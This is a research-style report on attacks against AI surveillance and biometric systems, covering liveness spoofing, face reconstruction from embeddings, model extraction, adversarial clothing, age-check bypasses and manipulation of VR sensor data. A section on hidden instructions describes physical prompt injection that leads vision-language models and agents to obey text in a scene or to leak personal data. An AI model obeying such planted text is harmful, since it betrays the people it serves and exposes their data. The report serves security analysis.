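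Fitzsimmons and Czajka used the same standard's measures for their reflection attack. Three liveness detectors, set to reject 1% of genuine faces, accepted between 80% and 96% of the attack images. But the experiment used photographs on a laptop screen in place of live attackers. Without the reflection, the detectors accepted those photographs as live 90% to 95% of the time, so they were already failing to notice the screen. Two of the three detected fakes somewhat better with the reflection. The researchers argue that living subjects would not have changed their conclusions, which is hard to accept for a test of liveness.

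ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover injected video, but a European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, does. Under that specification, testers feed false images into the software and record whether the system detects them. iProov's exercise shows that an injection can succeed, but one success doesn't provide an error rate for comparing products.

### From a false match to an open door or account

An attacker usually has to pass the match and the liveness check in the same attempt. Suppose a mask matches its victim 30% of the time and passes the liveness check 10% of the time. If the two results are independent, 3% of attempts succeed, and an attacker who tries five times has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. The results probably aren't independent, because a more lifelike mask should do better on both checks. Measuring how often attempts pass both checks is therefore more informative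 than measuring the two error rates separately.

Limits on attempts help a great deal. Paik and colleagues note that real systems often lock a user out for a while after a small number of attempts, perhaps tens. An attacker therefore can't practically adjust a mask or a projected pattern by trial and error at the door, but can still practise at home on an open model or a purchased copy of the same service.

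Most systems also require something besides a face. A bank may accept a login only from the customer's registered phone, or send a code before it moves money. An office may require a card, so that the system compares a face with one record instead of 10,000. This cuts a stranger's chance of a false match from one in 100 to one in a million. A guard at the entrance would notice a projector, a sheet of glass or a nylon mask, but nobody is watching when someone opens an account from home. Personal details are a weaker barrier, because the Chinese fraudsters bought them along with the photographs.

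## How could an attack on a surveillance model lead to a data breach?

An attack on a surveillance model could in principle expose footage, face data or account records. Manipulating a model rarely exposes data directly. It usually lets an attacker take another step that does, such as logging in to an account or walking past a guard. The large camera breaches at Verkada in 2021 and in South Korea in 2025 did not require an attack on a model.

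| Possible route | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|
| A wrongly accepted face opens an account | Has happened in a fraud case, though the aim was not to take data |
| A missed detection hides an intruder who then reaches data | Experiments show the missed detection; the rest is a proposal |
| Someone turns stored face embeddings back into faces | Shown in experiments |
| Someone copies a model by querying it repeatedly | A known attack on AI services in general; a proposal for surveillance |
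| Text in a scene makes a model disclose footage | Separate experiments show parts of it; the whole route is a proposal |

### A wrongly accepted face that opens an account

When a face login accepts the wrong person, the attacker can see whatever the account's owner can see. This happened with a government account in the Chinese tax fraud, but the fraudsters wanted to issue fake invoices, and reports of the case don't describe them taking records.

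The best experimental evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who rebuilt a face from the match scores of Amazon's Rekognition. At confidence thresholds of 80 and 90, their success rate approached 100% after about 60 queries. Most earlier attacks of this kind needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries, enough for a provider to notice or for the fees to add up. The researchers did not try to log in to any real system, so their success rates don't measure how many accounts an attacker could access.

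The damage depends mostly on whose account the attacker gets into. A bank customer's login exposes one person's records, while an administrator's login at a camera company could expose the footage of every customer.

### An intruder nobody was alerted to

Adversarial clothing can make a detector miss its wearer, but an intruder still has to get to the data. It might be on a video recorder in a cupboard, or on one of the small on-site computers that analyse video in systems like Yao and colleagues'. The intruder would also have to get past any lock or disk encryption. The clothing studies counted missed detections and did not test what a wearer could reach afterwards.

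An attacker who can interrupt a camera's connection may not need special clothing. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) simulated an attack that forces a camera off its Wi-Fi network and tested the resulting footage on several anomaly scorers. The interruptions could cause frequent false alarms, presumably because missing frames make ordinary movement look abrupt. They could also hide abnormal events, presumably because the frames showing them are lost. An operator is more likely to notice a camera that keeps disconnecting than a pattern on a shirt, but may mistake the attack for a network fault.

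### Turning face embeddings back into faces

Many face recognition systems store embeddings instead of photographs, partly to protect privacy. But an attacker can use an embedding to generate a face that recognition software accepts as the same person.

*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) assumes that an attacker has stolen a face embedding and can submit photos to the model that produced it. The attacker runs a public collection of face photos through that model and a second, openly available one, then trains a small network to convert the first model's embeddings into the second's. The network converts the stolen embedding, and an existing image generator that accepts the second model's embeddings uses the result to produce a portrait in under three seconds.

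The researchers did this for 1,000 people and submitted the portraits to four other face recognition models, each set to a false match rate of 1%.

| Model that produced the embeddings | Average share of portraits accepted | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 (ordinary) | 83.7% | 65.7% to 99.2% |
| IR152 (ordinary) | 77.2% | 58.4% to 95.0% |
| DCTDP (privacy-preserving) | 84.4% | 68.4% to 98.5% |
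| HFCF (privacy-preserving) | 83.1% | 66.5% to 98.3% |
| PartialFace (privacy-preserving) | 83.9% | 68.0% to 99.5% |
| MinusFace (privacy-preserving) | 67.6% | 44.5% to 96.5% |

Three of the four privacy-preserving models did no better than the ordinary ones, because they disguise the input photo but leave the embedding unprotected. The test used a lenient setting, and fewer portraits would pass at a false match rate of one in a million. The average for IRSE50 fell to 63.3% when the embeddings came from small, low-resolution photos, which are closer to what a surveillance camera records.

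Some systems scramble embeddings before storing them. Two methods, PolyProtect and SlerpFace, cut acceptance to between 6% and 15% on three of the four models, but the fourth still accepted 50% and 79% of the portraits. A third method, MLP-Hash, did much worse, with 55% to 82% accepted. That test was unfair to MLP-Hash because the researchers used the same random seed for every user, and the method is meant to use a different one for each. Splitting embeddings between servers helps only partly, since one model still accepted 32.5% of portraits made from less than 30% of each embedding.

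A thief may not know which model produced a stolen database. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier methods for reconstructing faces from embeddings, using embeddings from unfamiliar models. At a false match rate of 1%, about 1% of the reconstructed faces passed, no better than a stranger's photo. The researchers then trained five networks, each on a different family of embeddings, and a sixth that estimates which family a stolen embedding most resembles and weights the other five accordingly.

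This combination succeeded 35% to 47% of the time on six models not used in its training, compared with 92% to 99.8% on the five that were. When the software compared the reconstructed face with a different photo of the same person, success on the six models fell to between 19% and 21%. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of an attacker's chance of using the face at another company, which will have its own photo of the victim.

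In both studies the attacker starts with a stolen embedding, so a breach has already happened. Reconstructing the face makes the breach worse, because the attacker gets a picture that might unlock other accounts, and the victim can't change their face the way they could change a password. Kim and colleagues' attack doesn't need a stolen embedding.

### Copying a model through its answers

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes model extraction as cloning a model by querying it repeatedly and observing its outputs. The attacker then trains a substitute model on those queries and outputs.

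The simple threat detector described earlier shows how much the answers can reveal. It has 10,000 weights and one constant, so an attacker has 10,001 unknown numbers to find. If the service returns an exact threat probability p, the attacker can recover the score behind it:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 62%, for example, means a score of about 0.5. Each score gives one equation in the unknown numbers, so 10,001 well-chosen images are enough to find them all. If the service returns only "alert" or "no alert", each answer gives at most one bit of information. Finding every number to about three digits, which takes about ten bits each, would then require at least 100,000 queries.

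Real networks have many more parameters and don't reduce to a set of simple equations, so attackers settle for a substitute that usually gives the same answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) says that copying a simple model may take only hundreds of queries, while a complex one generally takes many more. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that explanations of a model's outputs can reduce the number. A surveillance service that highlights the part of an image that caused an alert might therefore be easier to copy.

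An attacker can examine a copied model without limits on queries. The copy is not a database of people, but the same review warns that it can leak personal data, for instance by revealing whether a particular person's record was in the training set. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) also describes copying as a step towards evasion, since the copy is well suited to building a transfer attack.

*The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (2019) listed this among the possible attacks on video analytics. These works describe the method in general terms and don't establish how many queries it would take to copy a commercial weapon detector or face recogniser. Products that an attacker can buy and online services that accept uploaded images are more likely targets than CCTV systems already in use.

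### Instructions hidden in a scene

Some newer surveillance systems use a vision-language model to describe footage. If the scene contains text, the model may treat it as an instruction from its user. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions into material that a language model processes. The attack works because the same model processes the user's request and the text in the picture, and it cannot reliably distinguish between the two sources.

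*QVAD* (2026), a research system for detecting unusual events in video, has standing instructions for its model to describe people, actions and "visible text". Text in the scene, such as words on a poster, could therefore enter the description on which the system bases its follow-up questions.

A model could disclose footage only if it read the text, obeyed it, and had a tool that could send the footage somewhere. The evidence is strongest for reading and obeying. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions on ordinary objects without knowing what the user would ask. The attack worked 70% to 98% of the time on ten models in simulated environments, and more than 80% of the time on a small ground vehicle with a camera. The tasks were answering questions, planning and navigation.

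In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used photographs taken with smart glasses in more than 200 places. The attacks' best success rates on 12 models were 96% in simulation and 60% in real settings. Some attacks used text in a language the wearer couldn't read or in fluorescent ink that people tended to overlook. The attacks changed the models' answers, for example by making a hazard seem safe, but did not extract data.

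Making a model call a tool is harder than changing its answer, because the model has to produce a specific command. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that instructions in images made leading commercial models produce exact outputs corresponding to harmful actions. The study concerned software agents that process screenshots, receipts and forms. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), injected text made simulated, text-only banking assistants send out personal data they had seen during a task, including passwords. Together, the two studies make disclosure by a surveillance agent plausible, but neither showed an agent sending footage to an outsider.

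The test closest to a home security camera gave a less alarming result. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) staged 17 short scenes in a home with cameras, smart lights and a television. In 14 of them, the assistant was supposed to do nothing. A model that used only video acted wrongly in none or one of these, depending on how much background information it received. Adding automatic transcripts of speech raised the number of errors to four.

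But the video model also failed to act in any of the three scenes that required action. One was a real fall, which every configuration with a multimodal model missed. A system that never acted would have been right in 14 of 17 scenes, or 82%, so the low number of wrong actions may reflect a general tendency not to act more than an ability to recognise false commands. Only three scenes tested television speech or on-screen content as a false command, and nobody had optimised the wording to fool the model.

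### Camera breaches that needed no attack on a model

Verkada, a California company, sells internet-connected security cameras to customers that include schools and hospitals. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, a hacker gained access to more than 150,000 live customer cameras in March 2021. Some of the cameras showed patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The hacker could also access audio recordings, customers' addresses and Wi-Fi credentials.

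The security news site Duo reports that the hacker got in through a support account with administrative privileges, then used a flaw in a customer support server to gain wider control. The US government's complaint alleged that Verkada had failed to require unique and complex passwords or to encrypt customer data adequately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports that Verkada said there was no evidence that the hacker had accessed more than some of the cameras of 97 customers. The two accounts are compatible, since the hacker could have had access to far more cameras than they opened.

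The South Korean case involved a similar number of hacked cameras, about 120,000, in homes and businesses. Police announced four arrests in late November 2025. The suspects apparently worked separately, and one hacked about 63,000 cameras, according to Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025). The footage was used to make sexually exploitative material, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025). Jo (2025), in *How IP cameras become South Korea's quiet privacy risk*, blames weak passwords, cheap devices and loose rules.

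Ordinary hacking can also reach many more cameras. Someone who finds a common password or a flaw in a central server can use it from another country to break into thousands of cameras, whereas a shirt patterned to fool the model affects only the cameras its wearer walks past.

### When the breach comes first

Many attacks on surveillance models start with the kind of access that a breach provides. To change chosen pixels in a video, an attacker needs access to the video between the camera and the model. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes unauthorised access to the video stream or to the device that processes it. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) assumes that the attacker can intercept the stream or has already installed malware. The attack on anomaly scores in *FrameShield* needed similar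 access.

Anyone who can alter live video in this way can usually watch and copy it too, so the live footage is already exposed. Attacking the model also lets the intruder hide a person or fake an event, which could lead to a second, larger breach. Access to one camera's feed doesn't necessarily include years of recordings or a database of faces, but an intruder might suppress an alert while an accomplice walks into the server room where they are stored.

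A wrongly accepted face can lead to a breach, because someone has opened a real government account this way. Experiments strongly support the possibility of reconstructing faces from embeddings, but this is mainly a way to exploit data that someone has already stolen. Text in a scene could become a more serious risk if operators let video agents send clips or unlock doors without a person's approval. For now, weak passwords and exposed administrator accounts are much better documented causes of leaked camera footage than any attack on a model.

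## What changes when the place being watched is virtual?

In a virtual environment, the monitoring software often gets its data from the user's phone, computer or headset instead of the operator's camera. Users therefore have more control over the input than someone standing in front of a street camera. Children have passed age checks with pictures of game characters, and researchers have altered headset data to mislead a model that detects signs of motion sickness. There is much less evidence of anyone making such a system raise a false alert about another person.

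### Passing the age check at the entrance

The chat service Discord and the online game platform Roblox estimate users' ages from their faces. Age estimation doesn't identify the person, so someone trying to pass as an adult can use almost any adult face, rather than having to resemble a particular person as they would at a bank login.

Discord was testing face scans in some regions by April 2025. In *Age Verification Using Facial Scans*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) looked forward to videos of people beating the system with disguises. PinkNews' *Users claim Discord's age verification test can be tricked* (2025) describes a post from about three months later, on 25 July, in which a user said they had passed with a picture of Sam Porter Bridges, the main character of the game *Death Stranding*. Discord's check asked users to open and close their mouths, and the game lets players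 change the character's expression.

The same character also passed Reddit's check, which used a different supplier, Persona, and required a head movement, according to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*. These reports describe individual successes, so they don't show how often the trick worked.

Since January 2026, Roblox, which also uses Persona, has required a facial age check from everyone who wants to chat. Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation* explains that the check puts each user in one of six groups, from "under 9" to "21+", and users can chat with people in their own and similar groups. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* reports that online videos soon showed children using avatar images to pass as adults. One child drew wrinkles and stubble on their face, and another held up a photo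 of the singer Kurt Cobain. Some parents also completed the check for their children, which put the children in the 21+ group.

Errors occurred in the other direction too. MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism* mentions a 23-year-old whom the software classed as 16 or 17. This kind of error puts an adult in a chat group meant for teenagers, which the check is supposed to prevent.

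These cases look similar in news reports, but different parts of the check failed.

| What happened | Was a living person present? | Was the age right for the face shown? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child showed a game character or a celebrity photo | No | Roughly | The liveness check accepted a picture |
| A child drew on wrinkles and stubble | Yes | No | The age estimator misjudged a disguised face |
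| A parent did the check for a child | Yes | Yes | The face did not belong to the account's user |
| The software classed a 23-year-old as 16 or 17 | Yes | No | The age estimator made an accidental error |

The pictures and the drawn-on stubble are presentation attacks, because the user showed something false to a genuine camera. Nobody calculated which pixels to change, and the children didn't need to know anything about the model. A picture of a middle-aged man passes as an adult because it shows one, much as the video in the Chinese tax fraud matched its victim because it showed the victim's face. Making the age estimator resistant to adversarial examples would not have stopped the game characters. A better liveness check might have stopped them, but it would have accepted the child with stubble and the helpful parent, because both were really there.

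### How much of the problem is accidental?

In its response to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, Roblox says that independent laboratories have tested and certified Persona's technology, and that the technology's age estimates for people under 18 are wrong by 1.4 years on average. An error of that size can still put a user in the wrong age group, because the groups are narrow.

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 1.4 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.75 years. The system would then estimate about 39% of children aged twelve and a half to be 13 or older, and so place them in an older group. It would estimate about 4% of children who had just turned 15 to be 18 or older. The real errors may not follow this curve, but any estimator with an average error of more than a year will often misplace people near a boundary.

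With so many users, even a low error rate affects many people. By April 2026, more than half of Roblox's 144 million users had gone through an age check, according to S&P Global. If the software put 1% of 72 million people in the wrong age group, it would misclassify 720,000. Most of them would not have tried to deceive anyone, and the operator could not tell from the age estimate alone which ones had.

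### What the companies changed

Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, told reporters that it was a misunderstanding to suggest the technology wasn't working, but the company made changes. The Daily Dot's *Roblox users are tricking the age verification process with “old people makeup”* reports that Roblox uses liveness signals to detect make-up and filters, and was testing continuous age checks. The company also told Ofcom that users can reset a wrong result once, and that behaviour that doesn't fit a user's age group can prompt a new check.

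Checking behaviour is the only one of these measures likely to catch a child whose parent did the face check, since the face scanned was a real adult's. It could also create a new kind of false alert by flagging adults who play or write like children.

ABC7 San Francisco's *Roblox launches 3 age-based account tiers worldwide* (2026) reports that Roblox launched three account types worldwide in June 2026, called Kids, Select and Standard. Discord announced teen-appropriate default settings for everyone, so users must show they are adults before entering age-restricted spaces.

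The evidence on whether the checks are now harder to pass is mixed. NBC News invited a group of children to try Roblox's video check, and a fake moustache didn't get them past it, according to *Roblox exec says ticking a box for age verification is ‘not enough’*. That is encouraging, but one informal test of one disguise is weak evidence about others. About a month earlier, Gioino (2026) reported on a survey by the charity Internet Matters, in which a third of UK children had found ways past online age checks. The survey covered many services and methods, including the use of someone else's identity document, so it doesn't measure how often a face check fails.

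An accurate age check also can't protect children from everything that happens after it. Australia's online safety regulator tested Roblox in 2026 and found that adult strangers could still send connection requests to children and view their profiles, according to Ars Technica's *Roblox must make changes after failing to block adults creeping on kids* (2026). An operator has to monitor what people do on the platform to find that kind of contact.

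### What can software monitor inside?

In a game on an ordinary screen, an operator can record text chat, voice, purchases, and each avatar's position and actions. A headset adds much more data about the wearer's body and surroundings. Cayir, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm*, examined 30 devices that show virtual worlds or add virtual objects to the real one. Depending on the model, these devices track the wearer's head, hands, gaze, facial expressions and voice. Many also have outward-facing cameras and depth sensors that map the room.

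The operator of a virtual world does not receive all of this data. Meta's Quest Pro captures images of the wearer's face to animate an avatar, but Meta stores the raw data on the device. HTC stores data on the user's phone or on HTC's servers. Manufacturers say they use some of the data they collect to detect abuse, such as spam and illegal content.

Text chat needs a different kind of attack from images because a letter can't be changed by 1%, as a pixel's brightness can. Qayyum, Butt and colleagues (2022) describe a typical method in *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses*. The attacker estimates how much each word affects the model's answer, alters the most influential words in ways that keep the meaning, and selects the version that works best.

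Some attacks alter a message in ways a person can't see. Qayyum and colleagues list one that used invisible characters and look-alike letters against a model that detects abusive comments. The model's score on a collection of Wikipedia comments fell from 95% to 19.5%. An attacker could in principle also search for harmless messages that the model wrongly flags, and send enough of them to overwhelm the moderators. The character attack is easier to counter than a pattern on a shirt because platforms can remove invisible characters and replace look-alike letters before the model processes a message.

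Movement can also serve as an identity check, because people move in characteristic ways. Cayir and colleagues describe an experiment with a system that recognised headset users by how they threw a virtual ball. The researchers extracted the path of a throw from an ordinary video of the user and matched it to the three-dimensional movement the system had on file. Someone who films a headset user might therefore be able to imitate them, and so get into their account or make another person's actions appear in their record.

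Qayyum and colleagues also present a case study of a virtual conference. Depth cameras and laser scanners capture each participant, and models build a lifelike avatar with the person's expressions and gestures. Other models translate the person's speech into the other participants' languages and transcribe it. The researchers identify possible attacks at every stage, from collecting training data to running the finished models.

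They present this as an illustration of a real threat, but they did not build or attack the conference. The case study is most useful for showing how many models can come between what a person does and the record of it. If monitoring software checked the transcript for threats, an error in speech recognition or translation could add a threat that nobody had made. An attacker could target any of several models, and a moderator with only the translated transcript would have no way to notice the error.

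### Misleading a model that monitors the body

*Securing Virtual Reality Experiences* (Kundu, Denton and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed experiment on headset monitoring. Virtual reality can cause cybersickness, a form of motion sickness with symptoms such as nausea, dizziness and eye strain. The researchers built a system that uses eye and head movements to classify a user's cybersickness as none, low, medium or high, then changes the picture to relieve it. The system blurs parts of the scene when sickness is low, applies a stronger blur when it is medium and narrows the field of view when it is high.

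This has much in common with a surveillance system. A model monitors a person and classifies their condition, and software automatically acts on the result. An attacker can cause a missed detection, so that a sick user gets no relief, or the equivalent of a false alert, so that a healthy user's view suddenly blurs or narrows.

Kundu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had broken into the headset or the cloud service, or could intercept the connection between them. They used the single gradient-sign step and projected gradient descent, along with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer:

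minimise ‖X′ − X‖ while f(X′) ≠ f(X)

Here X is the stretch of sensor readings, X′ is the altered version and f is the model's classification. The table gives the accuracy of one of the three models on datasets from two earlier studies. The first dataset contains eye and head movements from 27 people. The second covers 35 people playing two games and includes facts about the player and the game.

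| Attack | Eye and head movements | Game data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 93% |
| Single gradient-sign step | 52% | 64% |
| Projected gradient descent | 28% | 44% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16% | 20% |

Guessing evenly among four levels would be right 25% of the time, so the strongest attack made the model less accurate than guessing. Attacks built on one model also worked on another, though less effectively. When the researchers built the Carlini–Wagner attack on a different model, accuracy fell to 37% on the eye and head movements and 51% on the game data.

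The researchers' own figures cast doubt on their description of the altered readings as very hard to distinguish from real ones. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the correlation between the original and altered eye and head data was only 0.17, where 1 means that two signals rise and fall together perfectly. Unlike the other two attacks, this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, which may partly explain why it worked best. A simple check for implausible eye movements might detect some of these attacks.

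Kundu and colleagues then tested the system on 30 volunteers, who rode a virtual roller coaster for up to ten minutes at a time and rated their discomfort from 0 to 10 every 30 seconds. The average rating was 1.89 without an attack and 4.89 with one. It was 1.91 when a second model filtered out readings that showed signs of an attack, although the researchers had trained that model on the same three attacks.

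A rise of three points is large, and studies of this kind rarely measure the effect on people. But the paper contains at least one reporting error. Its text gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.12 to 2.69 for the average under attack, which doesn't include the average itself, while a table gives 4.26 to 5.54. The test also used only one ride, one headset and a white-box attack.

The discomfort scores don't separate missed detections from false ones. One volunteer left the ride feeling severely unwell because the system had not responded correctly. Another, who did not feel sick, noticed the picture changing because of a deliberately induced false alert. The researchers do not report how often such false alerts occurred, so most of the added discomfort could have come from users not getting relief when they felt sick.

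An attacker may be able to make a headset user ill without fooling a model. Cayir and colleagues cite a study in which flooding a headset's connection lowered its frame rate, and a low frame rate can cause nausea and dizziness.

### When the attacker builds the room

On many platforms, users create the places that other people visit. An attacker in a virtual world may therefore have designed the corridor, the door and the keypad, whereas a burglar can't redesign the corridor in front of a security camera.

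In *Illusion Worlds*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2025) built a VRChat world containing four tricks and invited 30 people to try it. VRChat is a platform where people meet as avatars, often wearing headsets.

| Trick | Participants who noticed nothing |
|---|---|
| A disguised or invisible object takes a click meant for another object | 25 of 30 (83.3%) |
| An invisible object blocks the user's pointer, as if the controller were broken | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
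| An invisible object over a keypad records what the user types | 30 of 30 |
| An avatar carries a malicious QR code that covers a genuine one | 30 of 30 |

Only 30 people took part, so even a result of 30 out of 30 is compatible with as many as one in ten people noticing. The researchers also built the virtual world themselves as a proof of concept, and planned more realistic tests. Even so, the results suggest that being careful would not protect most visitors from a hidden object.

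These tricks deceive people rather than models, but they could also mislead a monitoring system. Lee and colleagues note that a hijacked click can open illegal advertisements or malicious videos without the user's consent. If the platform logs who opened what, it will record that the victim opened them. An alert based on that log would be wrong about the victim's intentions even though every entry was accurate, and the attacker would not need to break into the victim's headset. The researchers did not test this, but it may be the easiest way to get another user into trouble.

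As a defence, the researchers built MetaScanner, which searches a virtual world's files for invisible objects, suspicious scripts and malicious links, and checks them against rules based on the platform's policies. They tried it on 38 virtual worlds and report that it found suspicious content within seconds, but they don't give the share of malicious objects it detected or the number of harmless ones it flagged. It could flag many harmless objects, because builders often have ordinary uses for invisible ones, such as walls that stop players from falling off the edge of a map.

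### How a false reading enters a digital twin

A digital twin copies a real place, so a false reading in the copy can lead to action at the real site. Dey, Barradas and Hakak (2026), in *Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse*, include among their examples factories that use twins to improve product design and quality control. Sensors and cameras at the site send readings to the twin, which updates its model of each machine, room or worker. Software then compares the readings with the model's predictions and sends an alert if they differ too much.

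A camera that feeds a digital twin has the same weaknesses as any other camera. If patterned clothing hides a worker from the detector, the twin shows an empty floor, and a robot that relies on the twin might keep moving. If a pattern makes the detector report a person who isn't there, the robot might stop for no reason. The twin can also make either error more convincing. A guard looking at camera footage might notice that the "person" is a poster, but the twin may show a human figure in the same place, with no sign that the detection was doubtful.

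An attacker who can alter a sensor's readings can also cause a twin that learns from them to learn something false. Suppose a pump actually runs at 60 °C. After each reading, the twin moves its expected temperature a fifth of the way towards the reported one and sends an alert if the two differ by more than 5 °C.

If the attacker suddenly adds 6 °C to the reading, the twin sends a false alert at once, and an automatic system might shut down a healthy pump. If the attacker instead adds 0.5 °C more at each reading, the twin's expectation follows behind. The gap between the two settles at

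0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 °C

which is too small to cause an alert. After 20 readings, the sensor reports 70 °C and the twin expects about 67.5 °C. If the attacker then stops interfering, the true reading of 60 °C is 7.5 °C below what the twin expects, and the system sends an alert about a sensor that is now telling the truth. An engineer who trusted the twin might replace the sensor or turn the pump up.

Real twins can be harder to mislead than this one. Many include physical laws, so a pump that seems to get hotter without using more power would look suspicious. A twin can also compare several sensors, so an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. A camera alert about an intruder in a locked room is less believable if the door has not opened and the motion sensor has detected nothing.

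The pump example shows how such an attack could work, but not how often one would succeed against a real site. Dey and colleagues reviewed research on the security of virtual worlds, including the technology behind digital twins, and concluded that most proposed defences were theoretical or had not been tested in real conditions. So an operator has good reason to check the original camera footage or visit the machine before acting on an alarm from the virtual copy.

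### Advantages for the attacker and the operator

Laboratory results from altered files apply more directly to virtual environments than to physical ones. Someone who uploads a picture or edits their own motion data can send almost exactly the values they computed, although the platform may compress the picture or smooth the movement.

Attempts are also cheap. Suppose an age check wrongly accepts a false face 2% of the time and allows three attempts per account. One account then gives an attacker a 6% chance of success, but 50 accounts give 150 attempts and a chance of

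1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95%

if the attempts are independent. A limit on attempts therefore does little unless the platform can recognise that the same person or device is behind all the accounts. At a guarded door, the fiftieth attempt would be hard to explain.

404 Media reported on a free tool whose maker claimed it could pass Discord's age check by letting users control a computer-generated man in their browser instead of scanning their own faces. Users had previously needed a suitable picture or game to fool the check. Using the tool is an injection attack if it replaces the camera's feed, and a presentation attack if a real camera films the computer-generated man.

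These advantages mostly help people who want to misrepresent themselves. To create a false alert about someone else, an attacker has to change that person's data, imitate them or trick them into doing something that looks suspicious. Changing the data requires access to the person's device or connection, as in the cybersickness study. Neither that study nor the VRChat one counted false alerts sent to moderators, and the age-check cases involved people passing as older than they were. The attacks on video anomaly scores show that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its alerts, but those tests used recorded footage, not a virtual world.

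The operator has an advantage too, because a virtual world can keep records that a street camera can't. A platform may record how old an account is, which device it uses, whom it contacts and exactly where its avatar was at each moment. With enough of this data, a moderator could replay an incident from any angle, or see that 50 new accounts came from the same device. Roblox relies on this kind of record when it asks for a new age check because someone's behaviour doesn't fit their age group.

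But keeping more records also exposes users to more harm if someone steals them, and some companies deliberately keep less. When Discord tested its face scans in 2025, it said the software ran on the user's own device and that neither Discord nor its supplier stored the information used for the check. That protects users' face data from a breach, but if someone later disputes a result, there may be no picture to show whether the camera saw a teenager, an adult or a game character.

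## Do these attacks work on deployed systems, and does anyone use them?

Computed patterns have fooled a few commercial cameras in tests. Artists, security researchers and privacy campaigners ran the best-known public demonstrations of 2026, but these worked most clearly on software that the demonstrators had chosen. Fraudsters and protesters have mostly used simpler methods, such as a fake video or a sign on a pole.

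### A shirt that hides its wearer from YOLO

The German artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes after police installed AI cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* describes a reporter standing in front of a camera while a detector drew a box labelled "PERSON" on a screen. The box disappeared when the reporter held up the shirt and came back when it was taken away.

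In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says that the demonstrations use YOLO and that the pattern comes from software Hu and colleagues released with their 2022 clothing texture, so the shirt is a new use of published research. The demonstrations are also an easy case, because the shirt is held still in front of a nearby camera. Huang and colleagues found the 2022 texture much less effective on people who were walking, though Weckert's pattern might do better or worse.

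Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* reports a similar result with a detector that runs in a web browser, which put boxes around people in the background but not around the man in the shirt. The test seems to have used Weckert's pictures rather than the shirt itself, so it was a second test of the software but not of the fabric. Weckert's website also labels several of its images as AI-generated.

Nobody outside the police and their supplier can say whether the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor. Weckert says that the manufacturer's name is secret, and makes no claim about any government system. The Berlin software also has a different task, classifying people's behaviour as normal or suspicious. The shirt could leave the later stages with nothing to analyse if the software first finds people with a detector similar to YOLO, but it might do nothing if the software finds them another way.

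### noRecognition and the patterned car

Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, started a project called noRecognition after he thought about going to a protest and worried that cameras could identify the people there. In *No Recognition*, Wilmore (2026) reported in June that the work was mostly simulated and covered 10 models. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* reported that by August Swearingen had run 31.7 million digital tests and was promising clothes that could confuse 11 models.

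The 31.7 million figure is the number of attempts, not the success rate, and a search that large will find some patterns that succeed by luck. Suppose a useless pattern hides a person in 10% of pictures by chance, and the software tries a million such patterns on ten pictures each. About 147 of them will hide the person in six or more pictures. Testing the successful patterns on new pictures would expose most of the useless ones.

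hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research, says that the patterns prevented detection in 148 of 240 digital trials (62%) with people who had played no part in the search for patterns. Those trials used a model taken from cameras already in use. On a public version of YOLOv5, the figure was 90%. The project also compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, to separate the pattern's effect from that of simply covering the body.

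Accounts of the 11 models differ. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* calls them all open-source. It repeats the claim that the patterns can therefore fool cameras from Flock Safety, a US company whose licence-plate readers many police forces use, as well as Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI's face recognition. But *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) says that Swearingen examined a model file from Flock's cameras. If so, the digital evidence about Flock's detector is fairly direct, but the claims about Axon and Clearview are still guesses.

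Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating any single model was "a solved problem" and that the goal now was to find one pattern that works on many. A wearer needs such a pattern because a person walking through a city passes cameras from several manufacturers.

The first public test on a real camera took place in August at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, where Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. TechSpot quoted Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." According to Bitdefender, the camera still records the car, but the software fails to identify it, log its plate or send an alert.

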